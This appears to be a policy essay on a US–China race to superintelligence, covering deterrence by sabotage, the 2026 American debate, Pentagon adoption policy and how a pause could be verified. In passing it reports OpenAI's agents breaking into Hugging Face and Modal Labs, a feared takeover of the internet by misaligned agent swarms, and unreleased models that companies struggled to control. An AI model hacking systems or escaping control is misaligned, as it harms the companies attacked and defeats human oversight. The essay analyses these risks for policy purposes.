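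When the risk is high, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint and neither gains by cheating, but fear of the other can still start a race. If a second state joining the race raised the risk by more than 20 points, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

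Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they reply, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it might win. But the case for racing assumes that governments understand the stakes, a project this large would be very hard to hide, and a rival that might win makes the leader's victory uncertain.

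Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers for a state that escaped attack. The first is losing control of the superintelligence. It would give a decisive advantage only if it came from a very sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden leap is when people are most likely to lose control. The second is that, if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

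In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. In the high-risk case in the table above, that chance would have to be at least one half. So a treaty can work with imperfect checks on compliance, but how imperfect they can be depends on how much worse a race is than restraint.

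This reasoning is persuasive against people who believe in a decisive advantage, because the prospect of one makes racing more dangerous as well as making losing worse. It is less persuasive against the structural version of the argument. A government that wants better models for trade, intelligence and cyber defence isn't threatening its rival with conquest, and may see little risk of war or loss of control. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction, writing in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which did not require a race to superintelligence.

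That distinction has become harder to maintain. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. In 2026, the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to the public and already use AI to help build the next ones. A government trying to preserve a general advantage could therefore end up in a race to superintelligence without deciding to start one.

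The two governments must also agree on how serious the danger is. If one believes the risk is low and the other believes it is high, the first will race regardless, and the second will then race too. An agreement might therefore require shared evidence about the risk before it required inspectors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such moratorium would depend on the governments believing that superintelligence would endanger them.

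### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could hold one another back without trust. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with secret cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. The three consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage and think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

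A credible threat of sabotage could change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma. In the low-risk case above, a state gains 5 by racing alone. Suppose its rival has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the racing state loses 10 if attacked. Its expected result is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4, so it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. The advantage argument would then favour restraint, because a bid for dominance would risk provoking an attack that ended it.

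*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade states to avoid provocative projects. But each escalation also brings states closer to war, and a state whose data centre is destroyed has to decide whether to retaliate.

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a government can usually tell when someone has launched a missile at it. No comparable event marks a bid for AI dominance. A new data centre might serve office workers or train a dangerous model, and a large jump in capability might come from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. A state may therefore attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the critics cited in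 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), has looked for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence.

States can also make sabotage harder by burying data centres, spreading training over many sites and keeping spare copies of the weights. A government that expected its rival to finish this work soon might attack before then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the prospect of attack restrains rivals, while Katzke and Futerman see it as a main reason not to race. Sabotage might stop one reckless project, but it is a poor way to manage years of ordinary progress.

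### The American debate in 2026

In June, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, describing how AI was beginning to help build its successors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

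On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The advantage argument gives little reason to reject this request, because the United States can have the means to slow down without losing any of its lead.

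Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed executive's forecast, but the period is about as long as the American lead.

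His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

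Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, so halving that speed would return the company to its earlier pace, which few people considered slow at the time.

The plan drew criticism from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had posted throughout that week about the need to win. Leavy's objection applies to the second step if the democracies take it alone, since Chinese developers would continue at full speed. It does not apply to outside evaluators, who needn't slow anyone down much, or to limits that China also accepts.

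Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman had raised much the same objection to advocates of a race. It applies to Amodei's essay because he warns about both loss of control and a Chinese lead.

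The White House chose to press ahead with AI. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could meet those terms without slowing down.

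Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson and others have refused to support a slowdown, citing China.

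Their objection is stronger against this bill than against most other proposals, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. The bill's supporters could answer that the United States has to show it is willing to stop before it can ask China to. But if it stopped before negotiating, its bargaining position would weaken every month as its lead shrank. A law that took effect only once China had accepted a similar limit would largely avoid this problem.

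In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei has moved towards a similar position, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits would not restrict ordinary development or military adoption. They would matter most to people like Chris Brose, who expect self-improvement to make a lead permanent. In their view, giving up self-improvement would mean giving up that lead unless China did the same.

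Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore thinks the advantage argument rules out a pause but not a slowdown. This position is consistent as long as the slowdown doesn't use up the whole lead. It also suits his company, Anthropic, because a slowdown would make it harder for competitors to overtake it.

### China's response and the talks

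China has responded to American worries about AI by agreeing to talk. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The Chinese side called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

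*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences from the two governments' announcements of the deal, except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless while the two sides only exchange views, but it would matter in a treaty banning superintelligence, which would have to define a forbidden level of capability.

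On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

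None of these announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI, so they are not a slowdown. The agreement on human involvement may change little, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day would still count as involved in each decision. But the talks weaken the claim that China will never discuss the subject. A channel for incidents and a common approach to testing could also help the two governments form a similar view of the danger. Without that, neither has much reason to trust the other's restraint.

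China has good reason to be wary of an American proposal for a mutual slowdown, because slowing down would keep China behind for longer. Amodei also wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks China's cooperation, so China would be accepting limits while the United States still restricted its supply of chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a plan to preserve American dominance. A ceiling on capability, or some relief from chip controls in return for inspections, would offer China more, but the United States would give up part of its lead.

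China would therefore have to prefer a mutual slowdown to the chance of catching up, and the United States would have to prefer it to the chance of pulling away. Both could do so if they believed a race was dangerous enough. Xi's remark about human control is too general to show that he believes this, and Trump's public statements suggest that he does not.

### The Pentagon's judgement on "imperfect alignment"

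In his strategy memorandum of 9 January, under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough" are greater than those of imperfect alignment. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and wanted officials to judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The Navy has since adopted the same judgement in its AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

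Hegseth's memorandum is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and they could keep installing existing models during a pause in development. They would have plenty of this work, since replacing Claude alone took about six months. The memorandum argues against bureaucratic delay, and it supports continued development only if new models would bring large military gains that existing ones can't.

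Even for adoption, the judgement holds only if three conditions are met. First, delay must be harmful, either because a war or crisis arrives before testing is finished or because an opponent gains from the delay. Second, failures must be small enough, or easy enough to notice and reverse, that the military can learn from them in use. Third, extra testing must reveal few faults, because otherwise it would be worth the wait.

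Suppose officials are considering three more months of tests. There is a 2 per cent chance of a war in that time, and fighting it without the new system would add 50 units of harm, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.02 × 50 = 1. The tests would lower the chance of a serious failure by five percentage points. If such a failure would do 10 units of harm, the tests prevent an expected 0.5 units, and Hegseth is right to hurry. If it would do 100, they prevent 5, and he is wrong. These figures are invented too, but they show that no single answer can be right for every system.

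Yet he applied the same judgement to very different systems. One of his priority projects was GenAI.mil, where a typical mistake is a bad paragraph in a memo that somebody will read before it goes out. Another was a network of agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and a mistake there can kill people before anyone has time to correct it. Since many units may use the same model, one hidden fault could also appear in all of them at once, unlike an individual officer's error.

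Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless unviable defense strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on military missions and for continuous field experiments. But he made deployment speed a focus of the monthly reports to his deputy without asking for an error rate in them, which will make it easier for officials to defend a hasty decision than a slow one.

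The evidence on China only modestly supports the idea that delay is harmful, because technical problems had so far kept the Chinese military from deploying models widely, according to the Center for a New American Security. Hegseth's judgement is easiest to justify for cyber defence, where an opponent can exploit a flaw within days and a faulty repair can usually be reversed, and hardest to justify for agents that can act on their own. The case for testing such agents longer has become stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six months after he wrote the memorandum.

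## Whether a pause could be verified in classified programmes

A government that stops training AI models needs to know that its rival has stopped too, including at sites closed to outsiders. If American officials suspected that China was training a stronger model in a military laboratory, they would have good reason to continue training in a laboratory of their own. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 report, quoted by Goldstein, that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". Classified programmes already have the guards, isolated networks and staff bound to secrecy that a government would need to hide continued training.

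A state could cheat on a pause by building a secret data centre, or by doing forbidden work in a known one that outside inspectors aren't allowed to enter. Satellite images may reveal a secret data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside a known one are doing.

### What would have to stop

| What stops | What a military loses | Would it accept? | What a rival must check |
|---|---|---|---|
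| Training more capable models | Future upgrades | Perhaps, if it could see that its rival had stopped | Large groups of chips, including hidden ones |
| Using AI for AI research | Speed of later upgrades | Perhaps, since current operations continue | What staff and agents ask models to do |
| Releasing new models | Nothing, if developers supply it privately | Probably | Private deliveries to the state |
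| Running existing models | Tools it already relies on | Almost certainly not | Every site with enough chips to run a model |

A halt to training would be hard for the Pentagon to accept, but not impossible. The 30-day rule would have no new models to apply to, and models already installed would keep working. Staff would still want faults fixed, such as a model repeatedly misreading a new kind of radar report, and fixes can require further training.

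The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would allow further training of an existing model, up to 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights could learn from about 17 billion tokens. That is plenty to teach it an agency's vocabulary, but it is also four times the text needed to distil DeepSeek's R1, so a state could copy a stronger model's abilities under an allowance meant for repairs.

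A ban on using AI for AI research would have little effect on soldiers at first, but it would be much harder to check, because a programmer who asks a model to make code run faster could be working on a supply database or on the next model.

### Models that stay inside the company

A pause that stopped only releases would leave the strongest models in internal use, where rivals can see them least. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that employees at both companies were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models.

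Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Halting releases doesn't stop progress, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor. The developer could also supply the model to an intelligence agency under a secret contract. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the general public, came close to this. The Chinese government would find it hard to distinguish a model that an American company uses only internally from a US government project.

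A state could also already have such a model when a pause begins. Its weights might take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive, and nobody can prove that no hidden copy exists. Outside evaluators with the access that Dario Amodei has proposed could at least report what a company's internal models can do, but nobody has proposed giving them the same access to a military laboratory.

### Counting chips

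Most verification plans start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, frontier training needs a great many of them and they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that very few companies make them: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, but Chinese factories would have to admit them too.

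Chips that buyers already own are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But identifying a chip's owner does not establish its location, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total.

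A defence ministry could hide its chips by buying them through an ordinary company, or refuse to say where they are. If it admitted inspectors, counting the chips would be easy. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate checking chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year.

### Watching buildings and power

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how large a data centre must be before outsiders notice it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022. The last two columns below add how long each site would need for a training run of 10^24 or 10^27 operations, the lowest and highest limits in the four draft agreements that set one. These times are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

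| Chips | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time for 10^24 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large cooling plant and heavy power use | 7 hours | 10 months |

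A strict ceiling is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. A site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the lowest ceiling in a month but would need 80 years to exceed the highest. But the highest ceiling allows models trained with a thousand times as much computation, and these may already be dangerous.

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every such data centre in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. None of the operators was trying to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

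Electricity records are of limited use for verifying a pause. A steady load of 10 MW could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill, and the records are available only if the power company shares them. A military base can make detection harder by running its own generators, closing its airspace and building underground. It may also have a legitimate data centre, and verification would then require finding out what the chips are used for.

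### Checking the work without reading it

Inspectors at a known site would mainly want to tell training apart from running a finished model. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast cables between racks of chips and limit the speed of the connections that remain. At ten megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per weight. Training methods that exchange updates less often could partly get around this limit.

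Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work. The operator would record a hash, or fingerprint, of everything that goes into and out of the chips. Inspectors would pick some entries at random, run the approved model on the same inputs on a separate computer, and check whether the outputs match. If 1 per cent of the entries came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95.

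Repeating a computation to check it requires the original inputs, which at a classified site are secret documents. If Chinese inspectors supplied the computer for this at an American site, their equipment would process American intelligence reports. Engineers might limit any leak to a thousand bits a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-weight model would take 250 years, but a page of text would get out in under half a minute. If the host supplied the computer, the secrets would be safer, but the inspectors would have to trust a machine built by the state they were checking. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but this is still far too slow to do for every answer.

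Inspectors might seek less sensitive information, such as the share of computing power used for training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that such overall figures would probably not be enough, and that cheat-proof checks would be most needed if an agreement covered military systems. Even overall figures can reveal sensitive information, because a jump in the number of requests at a military site might warn of an attack.

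As a compromise, each state could keep a small number of uninspected chips. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes in fast memory, enough for one copy of a trillion-weight model, so 1,000 H100s could run about 60 copies. That might be enough for intelligence analysts. A thousand chips would be far too few to reach the highest ceiling, but they could still exceed the lowest one in a month.

### Spies and whistleblowers

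Each government would also do its own checking, using spies, intercepted messages and purchase records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), gives special weight to independent checking by the United States and China, because neither would rely on the other's word.

Secret programmes have evaded spies for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. A hidden AI project with 1,000 chips might need only a few dozen staff, but one with 100,000 chips would also involve builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

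Legal protection for whistleblowers could make staff more willing to report violations of a pause. Someone with a security clearance who described a classified training run to a foreign inspector could now go to prison. An agreement would have to make such reports legal and probably offer the person somewhere safe to live. Staff may also not know that they are breaking the rules, since a manager on a compartmented project can tell them that a training run has approval. American officials might fear that protection would work better in the United States than in China, and so expose more of their own programmes than of China's.

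### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have counted weapons without learning how they worked. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

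Scher and Thiergart apply this method to data centres. They think that within two years both sides could feasibly watch the fences and gates so that no chip enters or leaves unrecorded. Inspectors could monitor the gates of a classified data centre as they did at Votkinsk, without seeing any documents.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails once the chips are inside a classified facility. A warhead counts towards the treaty limit whatever its intended use, but the same chip can translate a newspaper or train a forbidden model. The nuclear treaties also did not cover weapons laboratories, whereas a pause in AI would have to cover the places where researchers work. Small-scale cheating also mattered less under those treaties. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance when each side could openly deploy 1,550, but one hidden AI model might, if it could speed up the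 development of the next.

A state can also stop cooperating, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Military exemptions and two draft agreements

Most existing AI rules avoid these problems by leaving the armed forces out. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it still covers the civilian use of a model that the developer also sells to an army. The Council of Europe's AI convention, from the same year, also excludes national defence. Such exclusions may be tolerable in rules about consumer safety, but in a pause they would let any government keep training models by calling the work defence.

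The November 2025 draft from Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold. People could keep using existing models. Read literally, the limit on chips would force the Pentagon to admit inspectors to almost any data centre that serves a large model on a classified network. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

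Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" in July 2026, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Their plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the plan, says both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. Developers would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it, which would be very hard to do if they trained models on secret documents.

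According to the blog post, the United States could be confident of having located at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. The project's estimate, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, is less reassuring: an 80 per cent chance that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving clear evidence. If China held 15 per cent of the world total, as it did in late 2025, the upper figure would be more than 9 per cent of its own chips. The median estimate for the amount diverted is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before counting the chance that someone finds them later.

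Critics doubt the politics more than the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the Chinese Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security and to modernising its armed forces. A critical essay with the same title as the plan, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but contains no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious for classified sites, because somebody has to decide whether a general who turns inspectors away has broken the agreement.

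### How much checking is enough

The strongest argument for partial verification is that a hidden project would be too small to gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that a secret project using 1.5 per cent of China's computing power would need more than a decade to gain one. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough. A state would also need many more chips to use a powerful model widely than to store a copy, and wide use is harder to hide.

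Combining imperfect methods also makes cheating easier to detect. If chip records, satellites, workload checks and informants each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, and failed independently, together they would expose it 87 per cent of the time. In practice a state good at keeping secrets would probably defeat several at once, which would lower that figure. But a state does not need to be certain that its rival is complying. In the high-risk example of a race between two states, holding back was the better choice as long as there was at least a 50 per cent chance that the rival would do the same.

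A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could join the deal, keep a covert project and gain even without taking the lead, simply because the United States had slowed down. The objection is fair if the deal sets the same ceiling for both countries, since that would let China catch up. It is weaker if both slow by the same proportion, because most of China's chips would be under inspection too.

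Progress in software is a more serious problem. Researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computing power language models need for a given ability by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Those 1,200 chips would fit in a building that analysts couldn't distinguish from a hospital in satellite images. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, but a military laboratory could continue it in secret, limited mainly by the number of chips it had for experiments.

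The estimates of how slowly a hidden project would move also depend on where it starts. A project that began with a copy of a strong unreleased model would need far less training and could use the model for AI research immediately. According to the plan, covert projects are much more worrying if a deal comes after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that this has started.

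Partial verification therefore looks adequate for a pause of a few years on the largest training runs, if inspectors can count the chips at military sites. It is not adequate for a ban on using AI in secret research, or for a pause meant to last decades. Even the shorter pause depends on monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet and, according to Astral Codex Ten, should take one or two years to prepare.

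The two governments have not begun to work out such details in public. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how that agreement will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of incident would call for using their channel for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures now. Engineers from both countries could test them on an ordinary commercial data centre without risking secrets or committing either country to a pause.
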